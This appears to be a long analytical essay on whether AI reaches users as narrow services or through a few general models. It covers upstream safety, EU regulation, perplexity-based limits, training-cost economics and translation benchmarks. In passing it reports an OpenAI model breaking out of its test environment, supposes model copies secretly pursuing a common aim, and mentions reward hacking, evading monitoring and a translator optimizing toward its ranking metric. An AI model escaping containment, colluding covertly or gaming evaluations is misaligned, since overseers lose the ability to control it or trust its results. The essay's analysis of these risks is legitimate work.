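Defenders of the services view can say what would change their minds, starting from Shah's definition of a service as a bounded result for some task with bounded resources and time. Ngo expected companies to remove people from decisions for efficiency, merge their narrow AIs into one system, and perhaps tell it to maximize shareholder value. If a large share of AI work came to run on instructions like that, with no end date, budget or review, AI would no longer be reaching its users as bounded services.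 The rise of agents on OpenRouter doesn't show that this has happened, because an agent that spends an hour fixing a bug is still doing a task for a client. Data on how long agents run and who sets their limits would be better evidence.

Drexler's claim that generality facilitates specialization could also be wrong. It implies that a model fitted to a role should be cheaper, better or more reliable in that role than the same model without fitting. The claim would be false if one standard agent did every job equally well and companies stopped using fine-tuning, special prompts and separate permissions. His account would also be weaker if a model's role stopped predicting its behavior. For example, copies of one model that worked for rival companies but secretly pursued a common aim would be billed as separate services without acting independently.

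One commenter on Barnett's post suggested also asking "who is doing the business development?" In the original picture, each business finds its own uses for AI and obtains the tools. The company that makes the general model could instead build a product for every use, but the commenter doubted that any company could manage ten thousand products without handing most of the work to its AI. If the AI decided which products to create, then built and ran them, the commenter saw no real difference between that and a single AI in charge of the economy. In Drexler's model, AI also develops new services, but for clients who ask for them.

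## The case that risk now sits in the shared base model

The shop in the running example can tell its chatbot to discuss only orders, but it can't remove the chemistry that the base model learned in pretraining. It also has little chance of finding out whether the model would deceive a customer in some unusual situation. The developer shaped the model's knowledge and any tendency to deceive before the shop became a customer. Many people who work on AI risk therefore think that most of the safety problem can remain in the base model even when products are as narrow as Drexler expected.

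This view accepts Drexler's claim that AI reaches people as services and Barnett's claim that most services are built on a few models. It adds that services inherit abilities and dispositions through the models' weights. Addressing risk in the base model is also practical, because its developer can test for a dangerous ability once and correct a fault once, while few of the developer's thousands of customers have the weights, training data or staff to do the same.

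Traditional safety engineering assesses a machine in the setting where people will use it, so for a self-driving car it considers road layout, speed limits and weather. In *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) call this "downstream" safety. They use "upstream" for research on properties that don't depend on one application, such as a model's ability to evade human control or explain how to make a bomb.

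### Emergence and homogenization

The 2021 Stanford report on foundation models gave two reasons to look for risk in the shared base model. One was emergence, meaning that training produces behavior nobody designed, such as GPT-3's ability to learn a task from its prompt. Developers therefore can't rely on their plans to list everything a model can do.

The other reason was homogenization. Machine learning had let engineers use one learning algorithm for many applications, and deep learning then let them use one network architecture. With foundation models they began to share the trained weights too. By 2021 nearly all the leading language systems were adaptations of a few models, such as Google's BERT. An improvement to BERT could help every model adapted from it, but those models could also inherit its defects. The Stanford researchers worried about the combination, because companies were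 building on models whose abilities and flaws nobody fully knew. Researchers can separately measure how often services built on the same model fail together.

### Two tiers in European law

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, regulates both general-purpose models and the systems built on them. It defines a general-purpose model roughly as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that others can build into many systems. Regardless of how the model is used, its developer must document it, inform the companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

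The EU AI Act places stricter duties on models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model has such risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations, though the developer can contest this and the European Commission can add models below that threshold. The developer must also attack its own model to find weaknesses, assess and reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

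Under the EU AI Act, the duties for finished systems depend on how they are used. A shop that uses a model as a customer chatbot has to make sure customers know they are talking to a machine, but has few other duties. If an employer uses the same model, with identical weights, to rank job applicants, the system counts as high-risk, and the Act requires risk management, record-keeping and human oversight.

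The duties for model developers began to apply in August 2025. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The high-risk duties were due to begin in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed to postpone them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and to August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. With that delay, a model's developer faces enforcement well before an employer who uses the model to rank applicants.

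The computation used to train a model is a crude proxy for its risk, and it gets cruder as algorithms improve. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. A threshold of 10<sup>26</sup>, which American policymakers have favored, would miss them. The EU's threshold is ten times lower and may still cover them, but it too will become less effective as algorithms improve.

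### The objection from context

In *AI safety is not a model property*, Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) think that attempts to make the model itself safe can achieve only so much. Their main example is a phishing email, which may tell someone that a project deadline is close and that they should open the attachment. Nothing in the text is malicious. The harm is in the attachment, which the model has no access to, so a model that reliably refused to write phishing emails would have to refuse to write emails at all.

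Narayanan and Kapoor find the same pattern in bioterrorism and disinformation. Most questions a would-be bioterrorist needs to ask concern ordinary synthetic biology. Someone spreading disinformation can ask for accurate summaries of real news and add misleading context afterwards, which may be more effective than making false claims. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research in which true but misleading posts contributed 50 times as much to vaccine hesitancy as false ones did.

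In the phishing case, the model follows its rules perfectly and the harm happens anyway. This is a deeper problem than users tricking models into breaking their rules, which developers might eventually fix. Training the model to be stricter will make it refuse more innocent requests, and attackers will still get through.

Narayanan and Kapoor want most defenses against misuse to sit where attackers use a model's output. Email scanners and lists of malicious links stop phishing no matter who wrote the message. Companies that host models can also review accounts after the fact, which is easier than judging each request as it arrives, because an analyst can look at hundreds of queries and sometimes at the attack itself. Red teaming, in which testers play the attacker, should give early warning of what attackers can now do. Outsiders should lead it, because a developer that builds the best possible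 hacking pipeline from its own model may only learn of a danger it can't remove, and so has a reason not to try. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that people believe in safe models partly because it would be convenient, since companies could check a model before release and everyone would know whom to hold liable.

They apply the argument mainly to misuse, and even there they allow exceptions. One is sexual images of children, which are harmful whatever anyone does with them, so models should refuse to make them. They think the argument is weaker for accidents and for reward hacking, in which a system exploits flaws in how its work is scored.

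That limit matters more now than it did in 2024. No user misused the OpenAI model that broke out of its test environment, and an email scanner does not protect against that kind of failure. Agents also see more context than the chatbots of 2024 did. An agent that writes the emails, builds the fake login page and collects the passwords has enough information to recognize the fraud. The phishing argument still holds because a careful attacker can split these tasks between several accounts, but the attacker then has to do more of the work.

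In a reply titled *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, the legal scholar Cullen O'Keefe argued that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or its setting, and that blanket statements either way don't help. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept most of this, since they don't call alignment training useless. They disagree with the upstream view mainly about where most of the effort should go.

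*The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) makes a related complaint about the safety frameworks that leading AI companies publish and the laws that build on them. An international engineering standard defines safety as freedom from intolerable risk, where risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. The frameworks mostly check that a model stays inside boundaries its developer drew, which the paper classes as security. Keeping a model away from a dangerous tool can reduce harm, but it doesn't show that the remaining risk is acceptable across all the model's deployed uses, many of which the developer may know little about.

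Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, separate a system's capability from its autonomy, meaning how far it chooses and carries out actions without human approval, and from its access to tools and permissions. A system can excel at mathematics and have almost no influence on the world, while a narrow ability can have large effects through a powerful interface. Capability comes mostly with the model, autonomy depends partly on the agent software around it, and access is largely up to whoever deploys the service. The case that risk sits in the base model is therefore strongest for capability. But Sienicki and Sienicki don't think a system needs all three to pose a risk, because one with very little autonomy can still help a malicious user.

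### A limit based on perplexity

In November 2026, OpenAI proposed limits that would apply as far upstream as possible. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues that the many techniques of modern AI are mostly ways of "harnessing" intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a predictor on a very large body of data. If he is right, a measure of how well the predictor predicts also tracks the intelligence that those techniques harness. He proposes perplexity as that measure.

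Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. Suppose a test text has three tokens, and the model gives them probabilities of 1/2, 1/2 and 1/4. With natural logarithms, the values of −log *p* are 0.69, 0.69 and 1.39, which average 0.92. This average is the log-perplexity, or loss, which pretraining lowers. The perplexity is *e*<sup>0.92</sup>, or about 2.5, which means that on average the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.5 equally likely tokens.

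According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), OpenAI gives a log-perplexity of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a later model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. These differences compound with each token, so over a passage of 100 tokens the later model gives the actual text about *e*<sup>15</sup> (roughly three million) times the probability that GPT-4 does.

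Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70, though he doesn't know what they will be. He wants developers to commit to common limits and not to cross them until they can understand and monitor AI behavior well enough. A week later, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman argued more broadly for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. These limits could loosen as safety methods improve, and passing each one would require proof of adequate safeguards. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that they call perplexity their "closest approximation of model IQ" but don't suggest where the first limit should be or who would check compliance.

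Scores per token are hard to compare across companies. In the LessWrong post *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) notes that Anthropic cuts text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its score per token. If another developer's software cut the three-token text above into four tokens and its model predicted the whole text equally well, the total would still be 2.77 but the average would fall to 0.69. The score would move from close to GPT-4's into Pachocki's window without any gain in ability. Dividing by characters instead of tokens would solve this, but the companies would still have to agree on a test text.

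### Whether generality comes from pretraining

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 with a more basic objection in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan published Anthropic's own figures and calls loss an excellent research tool, but loss describes the raw pretrained model. It leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practices tasks and training strengthens whatever earns a good score. Kaplan writes that models learn to solve science problems, write code and be honest and harmless assistants during this stage.

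Faisal's best evidence uses OpenAI's models. He reports losses between 0.902 and 0.904 for GPT-4o, o1 and o3, so a limit on perplexity would barely distinguish them. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number, they score 127, 142.5 and 149. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss, about 0.876, but scores only 137. A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. Three versions of Claude Sonnet show the same pattern on a smaller scale, with nearly identical losses and scores of 130, 133 and 140.

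A limit could also change what companies do. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, highlights two of Anthropic's worries: that labs would try to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems, and that they would use the wait to find better ways to train. Kaplan would rather combine a capability score taken after all training, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research.

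The longer record offers some support both for crediting recent progress to the base model and for crediting it to later training. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that OpenAI's loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so most of the progress in that period must have come from later training and from reasoning. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best index score began rising 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when labs turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. Since GPT-5.3, though, OpenAI's loss has fallen steeply again, and the groundbreaking mathematics came after that fall. The newer models presumably had plenty of reinforcement learning too, so their results don't show how much each cause contributed. The earlier plateau may also be partly an artifact, since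 OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens during those years.

Pretraining alone doesn't determine how capable a model will be, but it is harder to tell whether reinforcement learning makes a model more general. Reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and coding. A model's score on a single index can rise by 22 points because it got much better at those tasks and only slightly better at everything else. Pachocki's word "harnessing" would describe that case well. A cleaner test would be to apply reinforcement learning to one base model, only on mathematics, and see how much its translation and legal work improve. A large improvement would mean that later training creates breadth as well as drawing on what the base model already has.

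The dispute mainly shows that "base model" is too narrow a target for the upstream view. Pretraining and the developer's reinforcement learning both happen before the shop gets access, so o3's gains over GPT-4o are still upstream of any product. But a regulator who examined only the pretrained weights would miss those gains and much of the training that shapes a model's honesty.

The EU's threshold handles this better than a perplexity limit would, because it also counts the computation used for fine-tuning. It is weaker when a customer does the further training. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model normally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original computation. If much less computation can produce a gain like o3's, a customer could make a modest model considerably more capable without taking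 on those duties.

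## Whether training costs favor a few general models

Safety duties on base models are much easier to enforce if only a few companies develop the models. Barnett expected few developers because he thought the cost of training would lead companies to build general models and then drive most of those companies out of the market. The first effect could occur without the second, since one general model might be cheaper than many specialized ones even if ten companies each train their own.

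### The break-even number of tasks

Let *F* be the cost of a general model, *a* the cost of adapting it to one task, and *s* the cost of training a model for one task from scratch. For *n* tasks, the general route costs *F* + *na* and the separate route costs *ns*. The general route is cheaper when

*n* > *F*/(*s* − *a*).

The formula applies only if *s* is larger than *a*. If adapting a general model costs as much as training a specialized one from scratch, the cost of training the general model is never recovered, however many tasks there are.

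In Barnett's hypothetical example, *F* is $999 billion, *a* is $1 billion and *s* is $1 trillion. The break-even number is 999/999, so the two routes cost the same for one task. For ten tasks, the general route costs $1.009 trillion and the separate route costs $10 trillion.

Barnett assumes that the two approaches cost the same for one task. He sets *F* + *a* equal to *s*, so a company that wants only a translator must spend as much as a company that wants a system able to learn almost anything. This could be roughly right for very demanding tasks. For example, a developer who has paid for all the knowledge in Drexler's superhuman translator has paid for much of what other tasks need. The assumption is clearly wrong for a task like reading postal codes on envelopes.

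Drexler's 2019 services report also spreads training costs, but it does not conclude that developers would train only a few models. It spreads the cost over a fleet of cars that all do the same job, so *a* is zero, while Barnett spreads it over different tasks.

### Cheaper specialists, weaker transfer, shorter lives

If a specialized model costs only $11 billion and Barnett's other figures stay the same, each adaptation saves $10 billion, and it takes about 100 tasks to recover the general model's cost.

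Real tasks differ in cost, so a developer would have to add up the savings, *s* − *a*, over every task where adaptation is cheaper. The general model is worth training if the total exceeds *F*. A few very expensive tasks can be enough. Once the developer has spent *F*, it no longer affects the choice, and the developer will adapt the model to any task where *a* is below *s*. (Customers face a less favorable comparison, since the price they pay usually includes some share of *F*.)

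Some tasks will still go to specialized models. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes farmers in East Africa who point a phone at a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis without a signal, because the model is small enough to run on the phone. A classifier for one crop needs little training, and adapting a large general model to run on that phone might well cost more. Small models also cost less per use, which the formula leaves out.

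The general model is less useful if little of its training transfers. Let *t* be the fraction of the from-scratch cost that the general model saves on each task, so that *a* = (1 − *t*)*s*. The break-even number becomes *F*/(*ts*). If *t* is one tenth and *s* is $1 trillion, the two routes cost the same at about ten tasks. The general route is cheaper beyond that, but it can never save more than a fraction *t* of the cost of separate models. At 100 tasks it costs $90,999 billion, compared with $100,000 billion for the separate route, and a company might give up that 9% saving to have a model that it controls.

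General models also go out of date. If a general model lasts one year and a specialist lasts five, over five years the general route needs five base models and five rounds of adaptation. The condition becomes *n* > 5*F*/(*s* − 5*a*).

| Assumptions | General model, $ billion | Adaptation per task, $ billion | Specialist per task, $ billion | Break-even tasks, rounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barnett's figures | 999 | 1 | 1,000 | 1 |
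| Cheap specialists | 999 | 1 | 11 | 100 |
| Poor transfer | 999 | 900 | 1,000 | 10 |
| Cheap specialists and poor transfer | 999 | 10 | 11 | 999 |
| General model replaced yearly for five years | 4,995 | 5 | 1,000 | 5 |
| Yearly replacement and cheap specialists | 4,995 | 5 | 11 | 833 |

The price of specialists matters most. Poor transfer and rapid replacement barely weaken Barnett's argument if each specialist costs a trillion dollars, but either one seriously weakens it if specialists are cheap. Even so, a break-even number of 999 doesn't rule out a general model, because an economy has thousands of tasks.

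The assumption that specialized models last longer is also doubtful. A translation model from 2020 translates as well today as it did then, but its owner will lose customers if a newer general model translates better. Fast progress in general models therefore shortens the commercial life of specialized ones too.

### What general models cost

Barnett's trillion dollars was only an example, and real training runs cost far less. In *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) estimated that the cost of the most computation-heavy runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. Epoch AI, the research institute where several of them worked, based that estimate on hardware depreciation and energy for the final training runs of 45 leading models. In a fuller accounting for models such as GPT-4 and Gemini, chips and staff were the largest expenses.

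Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) gives a faster rate, with training costs rising 3.5-fold a year. It also estimates that training computation for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and that a dollar spent on AI chips has bought 49% more performance each year since 2023. Dividing 5 by 1.49 gives cost growth of about 3.4-fold a year, which is consistent with the 3.5-fold estimate.

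Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, which charts Epoch AI's data up to July 2026, reports that the most expensive known training run now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times as much as GPT-4's. Tenfold growth in a little over three years is about twofold a year, slower than either of the other estimates. The data may not include the most expensive runs, because developers publish little about their newest models.

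Capital spending is much larger. In April, Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) put the largest cloud companies' AI capital spending at nearly $700 billion for the year, and Epoch AI describes AI capital spending as approaching $1 trillion a year. That is close to Barnett's hypothetical figure, but it isn't an estimate of *F*, because a data center can train a general model or a thousand specialized ones, or serve customers, and its owner can rent it to someone else if one use disappoints. Epoch AI also thinks most AI computation probably does not go to the leading labs' models.

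Anthropic's accounts for the third quarter of 2026, published in November as part of its plan to go public, come closer to showing what a general model costs its developer. Its revenue was $17 billion. Lü Qian of the Chinese business outlet Yicai reports in *Anthropic更新招股书* (2026) that it spent about $9.86 billion, or 58% of revenue, on computing and infrastructure. A final training run of $500 million would be about 5% of that spending. The other 95% would have to cover everything else, including experiments, reinforcement learning and answering customers' requests.

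Those uses affect competition differently. A company pays for its experiments once, however many customers it has, so their cost belongs in *F*. The cost of answering requests grows with the number of requests. A single supplier tends to take over a market when its average cost keeps falling as it grows. This tendency is weaker when a larger share of spending goes to serving customers.

Anthropic's average cost did not fall that quarter. Its adjusted operating margin, which leaves out stock-based pay and a large charitable charge, dropped from 19% to 15% while revenue grew by 47%. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, attributes the drop mainly to computing power bought at short notice, which costs much more than capacity under multi-year contracts. The drop may be temporary, because Anthropic expects to replace this computing power with cheaper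 long-term capacity. It has committed to about $895.4 billion of future spending, mostly on computing and infrastructure. Lü adds that about $69.8 billion of this is due within twelve months, and that about $213.8 billion carries termination rights or depends on conditions such as partners raising the money to build.

### How concentrated the market is

Barnett was right that few companies would train the leading models. Epoch AI names five labs at the frontier of computing power in late 2025: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI. Interconnects, a newsletter about open models, counts four substantial companies that sell access to closed models, whose weights stay private. Belonging to this group has become much more expensive. Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according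 to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

Revenue is concentrated too. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies together earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do. But the lead has changed hands. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue passed OpenAI's for the first time, at $11.6 billion to $6.7 billion (The Next Web, *Anthropic’s revenue passed OpenAI’s for the first time last quarter*). Anthropic's growth then slowed. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) attributes this partly to model quality, since users disliked several of Anthropic's models and OpenAI's Astra was impressive. If so, customers respond to fairly small differences between models, as Barnett assumed, and a leading company can lose them quickly.

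The best evidence against near-total concentration comes from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) takes each such model's benchmark score and finds the first day a publicly available closed model had matched it. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. The leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

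These lags grow by a day each day until someone releases a better open model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when its weights came out in November. Raschka also notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private.

Three months is near the low end of the available estimates. Epoch AI finds an average lag of four months since January 2026 on its own index, and its *Data Insights* reports a lag of six to seven months in cybersecurity. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, finds a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, so the private tests are probably the fairer measure.

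All of these lags are much smaller than the gap Barnett described when he wrote that a firm two orders of magnitude behind would have effectively no market share. If training computation grows fivefold a year, a hundredfold gap takes almost three years to develop, and a lag of 93 days corresponds to a factor of about 1.5. This conversion is rough because a follower can match an old score with less computation than the leader needed, by using better methods or training on the leader's outputs. Kimi's developer could therefore be much further behind in computation than in ability. That would be stronger evidence against Barnett's claim, because a firm with far less computation could still offer a competitive model.

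### Several competitors with the same fixed cost

The number of firms a market can support depends on how high fixed costs are relative to the size of the market. Suppose customers spend $100 billion a year on general models, and half of this is left after the cost of serving them. If staying competitive costs each firm $10 billion a year, the remaining $50 billion can support five firms of equal size. If the market and the cost of staying competitive both triple, the market can still support five firms.

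So far, the market has probably grown faster than the cost of training. Anthropic's revenue rose about twelvefold in the year to the third quarter of 2026, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of 3.5-fold growth in training costs. But OpenAI's revenue grew more slowly than training costs. It rose 18% in the second quarter, a rate that would not quite double it in a year.

Competition wastes money, because each firm pays *F* again for a model much like its rivals'. But this hardly changes the comparison with specialists. If five firms each train a general model at Barnett's price, the break-even number of tasks rises from one to five. The existence of several competitors therefore weakens the forecast of extreme concentration without supporting the 2019 expectation that developers would train a separate model for each kind of work.

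Prices are falling even though developers have high costs. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of running a language model at a fixed level of performance has dropped between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. More efficient chips and models explain some of the drop, and competition explains some of the rest. Interconnects describes how the cost of a task drops sharply once a freely licensed model can do it, while the best closed models shift to more valuable tasks. A developer then has a few months to recover its fixed costs from customers who want the newest abilities, before competitors offer the same abilities for less.

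A few months can be enough to recover the cost of the final training run. A $500 million run is about 3% of Anthropic's revenue for one quarter. The experiments and staff behind the run cost much more, and a shorter lag gives a developer less time to recover that money.

Prices appear to be under pressure. Price cuts on new models and contractual discounts reduced Anthropic's third-quarter revenue by about $600 million, which is small next to the quarter's growth of $5.4 billion. Mozilla found in September that the best open model trailed the closed leader by three index points and cost 60% as much. In Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026), Matt Rogers, who runs the company Mill, calls the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models "existential".

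Some of the followers don't need to earn back *F* by selling access to their models. Amazon can give Ergo away and sell the computing power to run it, and Epoch AI lists cloud services and advertising among the ways Chinese AI companies make money. A business that downloads an open-weight model pays nothing toward *F* and only has to cover *a* and the cost of running the model. Thousands of companies can therefore sell AI services even if only a handful can afford to train a leading model.

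The market may not support this many developers for long. OpenAI had an operating loss of $12.3 billion in the second quarter, nearly twice its revenue, and investors are covering much of the shortfall. If investors stop, some developers may have to merge or leave the market, which could still become as concentrated as Barnett expected.

Ownership of AI hardware is becoming more concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held about 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Several of them also develop models, so a lab that rents computing power from them may depend on a competitor.

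## General models against specialized ones on the same tasks

In section 39.2 of his 2019 report, Drexler doubted that any one network architecture would be best at all three of choosing Go moves, identifying faces and translating English into French. Purpose-built systems are still best at Go and face identification, but large language models have taken over translation. Translation matters most here because it was Drexler's standard example of a service.

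### Go and faces

KataGo, a free program that David Wu released in 2019, plays Go far better than any person. Its network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search procedure uses those estimates to look ahead. KataGo learned mainly by playing against itself, and what it learned is useful only for Go. Google DeepMind's earlier AlphaZero mastered Go, chess and shogi with one training method, but its developers trained a separate network for each game. This is close to the specialized-services picture of 2019, in which a general development process produces narrow systems.

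General language models have played board games much worse when they had to choose the moves themselves. OpenAI's o3 won a chess tournament for such models in August 2025, and the former world champion Magnus Carlsen estimated its rating at around 1200, the level of a casual club player. Newer models may be stronger. They can also download the Go program KataGo and relay its moves to the user, but then a specialized system is choosing the moves.

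But millions of practice games did not make KataGo, a specialized system, reliable at Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent to exploit it, and the opponent won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. It won mostly by luring KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, which KataGo wrongly treated as safe, and then capturing the ring.

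For face recognition, the best public evidence comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs vendors' software on photographs the vendors haven't seen. In its 2018 test of 26.6 million photographs, the best software failed in about 0.2% of searches, down from 4% in 2014. In 2025 the Japanese company NEC reported a 0.07% error rate in NIST's test with 12 million people.

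This software turns each photograph into a vector, a list of perhaps a few hundred numbers. Training pulls together the vectors of photographs that show the same person and pushes the others apart, so a search only has to find the nearest vectors. Drexler cites a method that found the 100 nearest neighbors among more than ten million vectors in milliseconds on one processor. A chatbot that had to process two photographs for every comparison would be too slow to search a database of that size.

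A general model would also make more mistakes at face recognition. In *Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models for Face Recognition* (2025), Hatef Otroshi Shahreza and Sébastien Marcel tested open models that accept images and found them well behind specialized networks when precision mattered. But general models are missing from NIST's rankings partly because their developers often train them to refuse to identify strangers, and so have little reason to make them good at it.

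### Translation contests with human judges

WMT, a yearly conference on machine translation, runs a contest on newly collected texts and pays people to mark errors in the translations. *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2024) reports that the best system was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a general model that the organizers had simply prompted. It was among the winners for nine of eleven language pairs, compared with eight for Unbabel's Tower, a language model tuned for translation.

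Automatic scores had placed Tower first for every language pair. Tower used a quality metric called COMET to choose among its own candidate translations, and the organizers' automatic ranking also relied on COMET, so Tower had in effect optimized its translations for that ranking.

The same thing happened a year later on a larger scale. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, evaluated 60 systems. Shy-hunyuan-MT, a small translation model from Tencent, came first in the automatic ranking for all but one of the pairs that people also judged. According to the human judges, Google's general Gemini 2.5 Pro was best, or level with the best, among machines for 14 of 16 pairs. These are some of the human scores, out of 100, for translation from English:

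| Into | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Shy-hunyuan-MT | Human translator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czech | 88.7 | 80.8 | 87.1 | 84.5 |
| Russian | 83.4 | 76.2 | 80.2 | 70.5 |
| Chinese | 83.8 | 84.0 | 88.2 | 82.1 |
| Icelandic | 77.6 | 68.0 | 63.2 | 87.5 |
| Egyptian Arabic | 60.6 | 77.0 | 3.2 | 78.5 |

The specialist beat GPT-4.1 in the first three rows. For Chinese it also beat Gemini, though another translation system, Algharb, scored slightly higher, at 88.4. In the last row, many systems wrote Modern Standard Arabic when the task called for the Egyptian dialect, and the judges gave them almost no points. The automatic metrics did not detect this error and ranked Shy-hunyuan-MT first there too. Part of a translator's job is to understand what the client wants, and the larger general models were better at that, although Gemini scored 16 points below GPT-4.1.

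The comparison isn't quite fair to the specialized models. Gemini ran with its "thinking" mode on, so it could write out intermediate steps before answering. It is also probably many times larger than Shy-hunyuan-MT.

### Translation in 2026

WMT (2026) again planned to have people judge the systems in 2026. Developers mostly use language models as judges in their own comparisons, which are better than the older metrics but still far from a substitute for people. Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026), in *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, compared both kinds of judge with human scores from the previous year. On a scale where 100 means perfect agreement in ranking and 0 means none, the best older metric scored 5.2 for English to Chinese and 8.6 for English to Russian, while the best language models scored 23.1 and 30.8.

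Cohere's experiment best isolates the effect of specialization. In *North Small Translate*, Kocmi, Bérard and colleagues (2026) took the foundation of Cohere's general model, Command A+, and trained it for translation. With GPT-5.6 Sol as judge, the tuned model scored 83.6 on the 2026 test texts and Command A+ scored 76.5, even though only Command A+ could reason before answering. DeepL scored 81.4 and Google Translate 68.2. Both Cohere models have the same size and architecture, so the seven-point difference comes from the later training. On an older and easier test, scored by an older metric, the two Cohere models performed about equally.

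The comparison includes no open-weight model above a trillion parameters and none of the leading closed models, and its lead author helps organize WMT. But it shows that tuning a general model for one job can still improve results. It also shows that the job now includes following a customer's glossary. When customers supplied one, Cohere's tuned model used the required terms 89.7% of the time, compared with 47.8% for DeepL and 38.1% for Google Translate.

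Tencent's Hunyuan team reports a similar result in *Hy-MT3* (2026). Its specialized translation model has 30 billion parameters but uses only 3 billion for each token. It averaged 88.5 across four general translation tests, just above the best general model that answered without thinking, Qwen3.8-Max, at 88.0. With thinking on, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 92.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 91.8. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 94.1, but it was also one of the two judges. A third model, used as a separate check, gave Claude the highest score, 83.3, and gave the specialist 81.9.

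A gap of half a point means little with judges like these. When Tencent's team showed its scoring method pairs of translations of the same text, the method agreed with the experts' preference 60% of the time. (Ten professional annotators averaged 55%, which says something about the task.)

General models can produce better translations by using more computation on each text. Wu and colleagues' Amsterdam group entered the 2026 contest using only Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.4. Each model translated every text eight times, trying to improve on its last attempt, and Gemini then made 142 pairwise comparisons to choose a winner. That much computation might be reasonable for translating a contract, but not for every product review on a shopping site.

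Tencent's specialized translation model is at the other extreme. A network performs about two operations per active parameter for each token, so this model needs about 300 billion operations to read a 25-token sentence and write its translation. Drexler estimated 100 billion per sentence for Google's 2016 translation network. Translation with a specialized model like Tencent's therefore takes roughly as much computation as it did then, but the results are much better.

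The labels "general" and "specialized" no longer separate the contestants cleanly. *Qwen-MT-Lumen at WMT2026* (2026) describes a 14-billion-parameter translation specialist that began as a general base model. In another paper from the same conference, *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026), a system called Lumen, apparently the same one, appears in a list of "strong general-purpose systems". Google's TranslateGemma, which the automatic comparison in *In the Blind* (2026) rates best for 11 of 16 language pairs in one group of tests, is a tuned version of Google's general Gemma model. (The metric, MetricX, comes from a family that Google also used in training TranslateGemma, so the usual caution applies.)

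Drexler was therefore right that translation specialists would be good business, but most of the successful ones get their knowledge from general pretraining. This fits his 2023 view that generality makes specialization easier, but not his 2019 expectation that separate bodies of knowledge would require separate learning.

### Finance and medicine

In March 2023 Bloomberg announced BloombergGPT, a 50-billion-parameter language model. About half of its training text came from the company's archive of financial documents, and the rest was general text. It beat open models of similar size on financial tasks, and for a few months it was the standard example of a company using private data to build a better model.

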